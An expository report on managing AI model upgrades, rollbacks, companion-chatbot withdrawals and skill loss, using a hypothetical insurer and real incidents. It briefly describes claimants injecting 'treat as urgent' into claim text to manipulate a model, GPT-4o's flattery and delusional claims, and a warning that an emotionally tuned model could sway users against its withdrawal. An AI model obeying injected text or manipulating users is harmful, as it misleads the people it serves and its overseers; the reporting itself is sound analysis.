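| Method | Remove conversations that led to justified complaints; add safety examples; rerun every test; begin with 5% of customers |
| Impact and limits | Harmful answers no more than 1 percentage point above the deployed version, 2 points above the first approved version, and never above 3% in total; any dangerous advice about an injury stops the release |

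The method section has to cover side effects as well as the intended improvement. If the plan measured only how well the model answered questions about policies, a model that had also become willing to help with fraud would pass.

The evidence for setting limits early is mostly indirect. In April 2025, OpenAI had no agreed rule for what to do when testers were uneasy about an update but its metrics looked good, so it had to decide once the update was ready and early users already liked it. The insurer could decide beforehand to delay a release for a week to investigate if two of its five testers object, even if those testers can't yet explain what is wrong. If the alarm proved false, the insurer would have used a model it already knows for an extra week.

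## Rolling back to an earlier version

Some faults appear only once a new version is in use, whatever limits its owner set beforehand. The quickest remedy is often to put the old version back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. This works if the new version caused the fault and the owner can restore everything that made the old version behave as it did.

### What the owner has to restore

Suppose the insurer finishes moving its claims to the new model on day 46 of its plan and discovers a serious fault on day 51. The provider will run the old model until day 60, so an engineer could switch the model name back in a minute. But the insurer also changed other things during the move.

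| Component | What the insurer changed | What happens if it restores everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Requests name the new model | The faulty model keeps answering |
| System prompt | Shorter instructions with fewer examples | The old model codes claims less accurately |
| Filter | Staff check claims below 90% confidence; the limit used to be 80% | The old model sends most claims to staff |
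| Tools | The policy search now needs a postcode too | The old model's searches fail |
| Stored memory | The new model has written notes about customers | The old model treats any mistakes in them as facts |
| Data format | Records contain "bodily injury" instead of "injury" | Programs that expect the old word miss those claims |

Forgetting to roll back the filter's limit along with the model could do more harm than the original fault. Suppose the insurer raised the limit to 90% because the new model's confidence scores are higher, and the old model reaches 90% on only 15% of claims. With the old model and the new limit, 34,000 claims a day would go to staff, who can handle 30,000. The queue would grow by 4,000 claims a day even though the model and the filter were both working as designed.

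Six components that can each be old or new give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The insurer has tested only the all-old and all-new combinations. Some of the other 62 would probably work, but the insurer doesn't know which.

In April 2026, going back to an older model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could leave users with an untested combination of that model and an instruction written for a newer one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added a line to the tool's system prompt because the new model tended to write too much. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Broader testing later found that the line lowered scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. A programmer who went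 back to Opus 4.6 would therefore still have had the harmful instruction until Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

In 2012 a partial rollback worsened an incident that cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The incident involved automated trading, not machine learning, but a partial rollback can fail the same way in any system with several parts.

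Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In 2003 the company stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

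In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter was gone. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

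In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The SEC doesn't say when staff removed the new code, so it is unclear how much of the loss the removal caused.

The old code had not been receiving flagged orders the day before, so removing the new code did not restore the previous day's system, although it must have seemed to. A complete rollback would also have stopped the flag from reaching the servers. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer, because it would have worked whatever the cause was. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

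Knight also missed a warning. Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case.

In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused trouble by bringing deprecated instructions back into use and changing how it interpreted people's posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the Grok team's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The team then removed the old code.

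In both cases, the danger came from old parts that the live system could still reach. An owner can avoid it by storing the old version complete and separate from the current one. The owner then doesn't need to delete old versions promptly, which would make rollback impossible.

### What a complete rollback leaves in place

By day 51, the new model has written records for 200,000 claims since the full switch. If the old programs cannot read them, the insurer has to convert them before it can return to normal. It can avoid this conversion by having the new system write both "injury" and "bodily injury" until rolling back is no longer an option.

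Conversations carry over too. When OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In a rollback, the older model continues conversations that started on the newer one. If the insurer's new customer assistant wrongly told someone that their policy covered floods, that statement would still be in the conversation after the rollback, and the old assistant might repeat it.

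Rolling back also brings back the old model's flaws. In the earlier example, the new model each day corrected 2,400 cause codes that the old one got wrong and made 1,600 new errors. Rolling back would reverse both changes, leaving 800 more wrong codes a day. It would reduce harm only if a new error did, on average, more than 1.5 times as much damage as an old one. That is plausible if the new errors delay urgent injury claims, but much less so if they mislabel one kind of burst pipe as another.

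After a rollback, staff who have started to learn where the new model goes wrong have to watch for the old errors again. If the fraud team has just corrected its spreadsheet to count "bodily injury", a rollback would break it a second time. Users can also care strongly about which version they get. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after people objected to losing it. The insurer should therefore announce a rollback to everyone on its list of dependents, just as it would an upgrade.

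### When the fault lies elsewhere

Two episodes at Anthropic show how hard it can be to find out why a model's answers have become worse. The first occurred in August and September 2025, according to Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025). The second affected Claude Code in 2026.

| Fault | Dates | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug of 2025 | 5 August–4 September | Sonnet 4 | Fix |
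| Second bug of 2025 | 26 August–5 September | Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | Fix |
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Old setting restored |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Fix |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Instruction removed |

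In 2025 the first bug affected only a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4, so a customer who repeated a bad request would usually have got a normal answer. The bug became more frequent on 29 August, three days after the second bug began affecting some Sonnet 4 requests. For about a week, either bug could have caused a complaint about Sonnet 4. Anthropic opened its investigation about a month after the first bug appeared. It said detailed user reports helped it isolate the two bugs, and by 17 September it was referring to three issues.

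Switching to an older model would not have reliably helped. A customer who moved from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 3.5 or Opus 3 in late August could have run into the second bug there. Three models of different ages got worse in the same two weeks, which suggests that the fault was in the software around the models rather than in their weights.

Anthropic's problems in 2026 again had overlapping causes. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

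The bug that deleted earlier reasoning was especially hard to find. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the bug made it do so at every later step as well. The model then lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from engineers, who took over a week to confirm the cause.

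Anthropic restored the longer reasoning setting on 7 April, but the other bug continued until 10 April. Anyone who judged the reversal by complaints in those three days could have concluded that it had failed, and might have undone it.

The insurer can reduce this confusion by testing both models before it rolls back. It already has 100 past claims whose causes the old model has always coded correctly. If the old model still gets them right and the new one doesn't, the new model is probably at fault. If both now make mistakes, the cause is probably something they share, such as the provider's software or the insurer's policy search, and a rollback would not fix it.

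### When no earlier version is available

Customers of a hosted model can roll back to an earlier version only until the provider retires it. Most of the open-source changes that Kim studied came after the provider had retired the old model, so those developers could not go back if the new one disappointed them. ChatGPT users were in a similar position in March 2026, when OpenAI stopped offering GPT-5.1 and moved their GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it had released six days earlier.

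The insurer's 14 spare days may also be too few. A monthly report has slightly less than an even chance of running then. If it first runs with the new model's records on day 65, any fault will appear after the old model has gone. The insurer should run such reports early, while it can still go back. After day 60, the second provider is its closest substitute for an earlier version, which is another reason to keep sending that provider some claims every day.

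### Going back, stopping or going forward

Tesla rolled back its Full Self-Driving beta to gain time to fix a new version. The beta is a driver-assistance system and does not make a car autonomous. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 to a limited group of drivers. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking.

Tesla described its response in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Within hours it cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both. By evening its engineers had traced the problem to two chips that could lose contact when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that analyse video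 then ran inconsistently and misjudged the speed of other vehicles.

Tesla tested a corrected version overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and switched the safety features back on in cars that had installed it. Switching off emergency braking temporarily removed a protection those drivers might have needed. But sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash, and cars that received the correction promptly were without the protection for only about a day. Tesla knew of 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault, and of no crashes or injuries.

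On Tuesday, with the correction already on its way, Tesla decided to issue a recall. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the recall covered 11,704 cars, a figure Tesla later revised to 11,728. Owners did not need to take their cars anywhere, and all the cars had the corrected software or a later version by 12 November. The recall added a public account of the fault, which a quiet rollback would not have produced.

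In April 2026, Waymo updated its driverless cars instead of rolling them back to an earlier version after one of them, with nobody inside, encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company tightened its bad-weather restrictions the same day, changed its mapping and installed an interim update on all affected cars. It began a recall four days later. Rolling back would have helped only if an earlier version handled floods better.

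The best first step depends on what the owner knows and how quickly the harm is growing.

| Situation | First step |
|---|---|
| The new version is at fault, and the old one is complete and less harmful | Roll back |
| Harm is growing by the minute and nobody knows the cause | Stop the system, if stopping does less harm |
| The old version has the same fault or a worse one | Restrict the new version and repair it |
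| The old version is gone or cannot read current records | Restrict the new version, or use the fallback |
| Both versions have become worse | Look for the fault in what they share |

### Preparing a rollback

The insurer should give each release a single number that covers the exact model snapshot, prompt, filter settings, tools and data formats. An engineer can then roll back by restoring all of release 12, for example, without having to remember each separate change. The insurer can't save the provider's own filters this way, so it should rerun a short test after restoring everything else. If it runs several servers, a second person should check each one.

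It should also rehearse the rollback, ideally before the staged switch begins and again while the new model is handling 5% of claims. The second rehearsal tests whether the old version can read records the new one has written, and shows how long a rollback takes. If a rollback takes three hours and claims arrive evenly through the day, the faulty version will handle another 5,000 claims before the old one takes over.

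Rehearsals can also cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its main failure, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. The insurer's rehearsal should therefore end with a check that every live program is using live data again.

While the old model is still available, any supervisor on duty should be able to order a rollback when an agreed signal appears. The signals can be the same ones that stop the staged switch, but they have to reach someone who can act on them, unlike Knight's 97 emails. In June 2025, OpenAI updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of answers. It began rolling the update back less than a week later, after automated monitoring detected more content flags.

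Monitoring should cover a model's settings as well as its answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on problems in its "Extended" mode, and did not restore the old level until 4 February. A nightly check of the live settings against the approved ones could have caught the change within a day.

Before relying on release 12, the insurer should test it against every fault it has fixed since. Suppose claimants had discovered that release 12 would mark a claim as urgent if they wrote "treat as urgent" in the description, and release 13 stopped this. Rolling back would let them do it again. The insurer could add the fix to release 12, but it would never have used that combination, so it would need to test it as a new release. It is better to do this work before the switch than after a failure.

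After the rollback, the insurer still has to correct the faulty version's errors. At 1,600 new errors a day, five days of full use would leave 8,000 wrongly coded claims that the old model would have coded correctly. The insurer can find many of them by running the old model on the 200,000 claims from those days and having staff check the ones where the two models disagree. It has nine days to do this before the provider retires the old model.

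## Withdrawing a system that people are attached to

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some objectors had lost a working tool, while others wrote as if a friend had died. Tests of a replacement model do not reveal the second kind of harm.

### GPT-4o's two removals from ChatGPT

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance but did not warn users that they would lose the older models. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

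Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back and admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake. GPT-4o returned as an option for paying users.

In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. People who used GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it during the conversations when they most wanted it.

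On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got 15 days' notice, far less than the six months OpenAI usually promises developers. The company said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Newer models let users choose a friendly style and adjust its warmth.

The retirement went ahead on schedule, though business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations continued on newer models. Developers kept access to fixed snapshots of GPT-4o, but on 17 February OpenAI removed the alias that gave them the version used in ChatGPT.

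### How many people 0.1% could be

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000. The daily number may have been lower, because not all weekly users use ChatGPT every day. But the daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

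The percentage also depends on who could choose the model. If 5% of users paid for ChatGPT and only paying users could select GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it.

Most of these people were probably not attached to the model. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a US and UK survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with one, and no age group had a higher rate. If 5% of 700,000 users felt such a bond, that would still be 35,000 people.

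### Would keeping the model have prolonged harm?

One user quoted by Platformer wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". For users like this one, retiring the model took away support they relied on.

Critics, including people who have sued OpenAI, hold that the model's flattery was harmful, so keeping the model would have prolonged the harm. The April 2025 update had shown how extreme that flattery could become. Platformer also cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 published chats, which found dozens in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. People chose which chats to publish, so the analysis can't show how common such conversations were. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o, but did not give a safety reason in its retirement notice.

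Research on another service gives the critics some support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers corrected for the many participants who dropped out, but people may also have turned to chatbots more as their lives got worse.

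Even if long use of a chatbot harms people, suddenly withdrawing it may not help them. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a woman surnamed Chen who modelled a chatbot on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The chatbot made her cling to the past, but when the company withdrew it, she was overcome with grief and paid to create another copy elsewhere. Both sides of the GPT-4o dispute could be right about her, since she may have been harmed both by using the chatbot and by losing it.

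The strength of a protest against a model's withdrawal cannot show whether the model helped or harmed its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. They might then protest in either case.

### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for practical tasks, and some did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories, so grief was far from universal even among people using the hashtag.

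Posts about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that offering a choice of model might reduce anger about how a company made its decision, but would not necessarily console people who felt bereaved.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, running to the end of March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted it to keep or restore GPT-4o, and about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. These percentages are provisional because human checks of the classification are incomplete.

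Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given notice that time. But the average account wrote almost ten posts, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people were upset.

### Replika, Soulmate and Moxie

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion for friendship or romance. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

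De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Posts containing terms such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63. Because people were also posting far more in total, the share of such posts rose less steeply, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Negative posts did not increase in the same way in early 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal is the likely cause.

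A later study by De Freitas and colleagues covered 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that in the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed a loss of attachment also mentioned mental health. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 0.65%, which was a share of all posts.

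Soulmate, another companion app, closed in 2023 after its owner sold the company. Users had about a week's notice, according to Futurism. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another service. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University's account of the study.

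Moxie was a robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, shut down in 2024 after a funding round collapsed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) cites a case study that found substantial emotional and technical burdens on families. Embodied warned its customers and released OpenMoxie, which was meant to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers.

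### How much distress, and for how long

Do and colleagues provide the broadest measurements. They listed 30 changes or closures affecting AI companions and, for 19 of them, analysed a total of 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language and three unrelated forums to help account for wider trends.

After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed distress rose by 10% for anxiety, 6% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. If 200 of a forum's 10,000 daily posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would mean about 22 more a day.

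These increases are much smaller than the most widely shared posts suggest, but they do not measure how many people became ill. People who were already distressed may have posted more. The classifiers also make mistakes. When two of the Replika researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad, only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

Stress declined by about 0.4% a day after the initial rise. At that rate, the increase would disappear in about 15 days, just after the study period ended. In the Replika study, posts remained unusually negative for nearly a month, but the data ended on 28 February, so the effect may have lasted longer. Neither study followed the same people for months or assessed them clinically.

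A provider could measure how a withdrawal affects users much better than outside researchers can. It could ask a random sample of users the same questions about their well-being before announcing the withdrawal, in the week after it and three months later. The sample would include people who never post about the service.

### Which precautions have evidence behind them

| Choice | Evidence | Main gap |
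|---|---|---|
| Warning users | An experiment found less feeling of loss | No comparison of different notice periods |
| Ending gradually | Cases only | No direct test |
| Letting users go back | An experiment found less mourning | Scenario was imaginary |
| Exporting conversations | Less loneliness after events with some practical help | Export not separated from other help |
| Imitating the old personality | Users' accounts, many of them disappointed | No measure of benefit or harm |
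| Crisis support | No direct test | Effect unknown |
| Special care for children | Case study of Moxie | No comparison of approaches |

Warning users in advance has the clearest support. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if researchers warned them before ending an immersive AI interaction, particularly if they were strongly attached. In their own study, people's immediate reactions did not clearly differ by whether companies had given adequate information beforehand, but expressions of depression grew faster over the following days when companies had not.

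Platformer argues for several months' notice before a model is withdrawn, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That is reasonable for a model whose main fault is its age, but it may be too long for one that feeds users' delusions. In that case, the owner could restrict the dangerous conversations immediately and give notice before withdrawing the rest.

China's largest companion closures were less gradual than they looked. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both ended their companion features on 15 July 2026. Doubao kept the data until 15 October and let users move their characters to a sister app. During those three months, users could still save their data, but they could no longer talk to their characters on Doubao, even to say goodbye (爱范儿, *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去*, 2026).

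Letting people return to the old version may reduce their sense of loss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the update made their companion cold, they rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if they could go back. When the companion had not changed, the option to go back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. An owner should therefore offer the option only when something has changed. It can ease a transition, as it may have done for GPT-4o between August and February, but only while the old model remains available.

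Practical help from the company, such as exports, refunds or continued access, is associated with a milder first reaction. In Do and colleagues' study, the odds of lonely language rose 49% more when the company offered no such help. The gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day, a rate that would close it in about ten days. Companies offered help in only 8 of the 30 events.

An exported conversation preserves what a character said, but not how it would answer next, which also depends on the model, its memory and its safety rules. Sixth Tone describes a student named Li who saved screenshots and recordings of her companion, then built similar characters on other services, but each one disappointed her. Exports are still worth providing because users cannot recover the conversations after deletion, and some may want a record more than a replacement.

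Imitating the old personality is harder to judge. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which drew on interviews, a survey and Reddit posts, found that some users already write instructions to preserve a companion through updates. But a faithful copy of GPT-4o would also copy its flattery. An owner could keep a familiar name and tone without the habit of agreeing with everything. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) argue for deliberate endings. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, they want companies to help users towards new activities and relationships instead of repeated attempts to revive the old chatbot.

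Crisis support is worth providing even without a direct test of whether it helps, because a user may be suicidal and a helpline link is easy to provide. In 2023, volunteer moderators posted suicide-prevention links for Replika users. The company should have posted the links itself and should have had trained staff ready to answer messages. Support should start with the announcement, since that is when users learn of the loss.

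Companies need separate plans for children. Do and colleagues found no clear difference for events affecting vulnerable groups, but they had few such events, and their data came from Reddit, where young children do not post. A company closing a product like Moxie should tell parents first and give them a simple explanation to use with the child. It should also keep the product running long enough for a planned goodbye.

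Teenagers may react badly even to a justified restriction. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended their access to it in late 2025. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban "much-needed" but report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

### What the law requires

Rules issued in April by China's internet regulator and four other government departments led to the closures of July 2026. The rules ban services that induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships, according to Sixth Tone. Companies must also warn users against relying too heavily on such apps and may not make replacing social interaction a goal of their service, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

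Companies had about three months to prepare after the rules were published, but Doubao's users received their shutdown notice only in early July. An earlier announcement would have given them more time and still met the deadline. A December 2025 draft of the rules also directed providers to give notice before taking such functions offline, so a company planning a closure in China should check whether the final text includes that duty.

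US state laws on companion chatbots mainly cover services that are still running. New York's law, in force since November 2025, and California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to remind children to take breaks. Neither law sets a notice period for closing a service or requires the operator to export conversations. The duty to respond to suicidal thoughts still applies during a service's final weeks, when users may be most upset.

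A company that has run out of money may be unable to end its service carefully. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) reported the company's bankruptcy in October. According to 爱范儿, Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8–9 million a month. If it found no viable buyer, it might close. Users could then export their data, but had no promise that their characters would survive. At that rate of loss, 60 days of notice would cost $16–18 million, nearly as much as the $20 million Disney was preparing to bid for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A companion service therefore needs to set aside money for its closure while it can still afford to.

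## Keeping the skills and knowledge to work without the system

A company can lose its ability to work without an AI system years before it withdraws the system, and find out only after the withdrawal. The insurer's fallback relies on its staff being able to sort 30,000 claims a day by hand. They could do this when it was their daily work, but the assistant has sorted the claims since then.

Staff may no longer be able to do a task without the system. The organisation may also no longer know why it built and set up the system as it did. Staff can relearn a skill through training, but they can't learn from a course why a former colleague chose an 80% confidence limit.

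### Why unused skills fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about people who supervise industrial plants. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but has since only watched the automatic controls may perform like a beginner again. An experienced operator brings the plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions.

Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people also need to apply their knowledge and see the results, so classroom teaching without practice achieves little. Operators usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

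Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Some also worried that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators, who had skills that their successors would never have had.

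### A company that switched off its accounting software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes both problems at a Finnish IT-services company with almost 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. For more than a decade, AccComp's accountants had used a specialised program, which the study calls FixSyst, to handle fixed assets, such as equipment that a company keeps for years. FixSyst used fixed rules, not machine learning.

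Companies depreciate these assets, which means spreading their cost over several years. In Finland a company can record depreciation in its accounts but postpone it for tax, so the two sets of figures can differ, and after a few years the difference is hard to trace. FixSyst calculated both sets and filled in the tax forms.

In 2015 AccComp decided to replace FixSyst and its general accounting system with one new system that did not automate this work. The accountants now had to calculate depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, but one had forgotten how and another had never done it without FixSyst.

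The accountants had trusted FixSyst so completely that they rarely opened its built-in explanations. They also got little out of seminars on new tax rules, because they knew the program would apply the rules for them. So when the company asked what the new system should do, they could not give a full answer. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically", one said. The company left a "luxury feature" out of the new system, and it turned out that this feature had allocated depreciation differences to the assets. The balance sheet stopped matching, and one accountant said it took a year for anyone to notice that nobody had made the allocations.

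The accountants recovered in several ways. They studied the regulations and copied FixSyst's tax form into a spreadsheet. FixSyst was still installed, so they could look up old cases and compare its figures with their own. They solved problems together and wrote manuals, which they could also use to train new colleagues. AccComp sent them on courses and paid FixSyst's maker for advice on the hardest cases. Even so, one accountant who had handled fixed assets as a side task now spent most of her time on them.

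The study rests on 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems, and nobody had tested their skills before or after the change. Manual calculation is slow, so even a fully skilled accountant would have had some of the extra work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the accountants had forgotten several routine tasks, but this fits only one of the two accountants. The difference matters for planning because a refresher may be enough for someone who has forgotten a task but not for someone who never learned it.

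Frimpong calls such losses "capability debris" and warns that organisations often expect the skills to return by themselves. AccComp's accountants had to work to regain theirs, even though they could consult the old program. The insurer will have only its archive of claims and answers, and experienced staff should correct a few thousand of those answers before anyone learns from them.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

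Medicine has better measurements. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. After the tool was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor could use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

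The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided procedures, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

Other changes could explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study did not make clear how patients were selected or report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible causes.

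At least one known difference between the two groups of patients should have raised the detection rate. Women made up 62% of patients before the tool arrived and 55% after, and men are more likely to have adenomas. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays a further objection that if the doctors had really lost skill, they should also have found fewer adenomas per procedure and fewer advanced ones, yet neither number fell significantly. The point about adenomas per procedure is weak because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop. The rate of advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per procedure, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

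Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes research by Okumura and colleagues, who followed one centre for three years and saw no fall in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the system.

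*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that more closely resembled the withdrawal of an AI system. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

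| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the tool is gone.

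That is plausible, but the trial is a weak test for experienced doctors. The AI never improved their results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the Polish doctors might have been missing. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that the field needs more research and has "no established solution against deskilling right now".

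The insurer should therefore expect its staff to do worse at first, but it can't tell from these studies how long the decline would last. The doctors had used AI for months, while AccComp's accountants had relied on FixSyst for years.

### Programming and other office work

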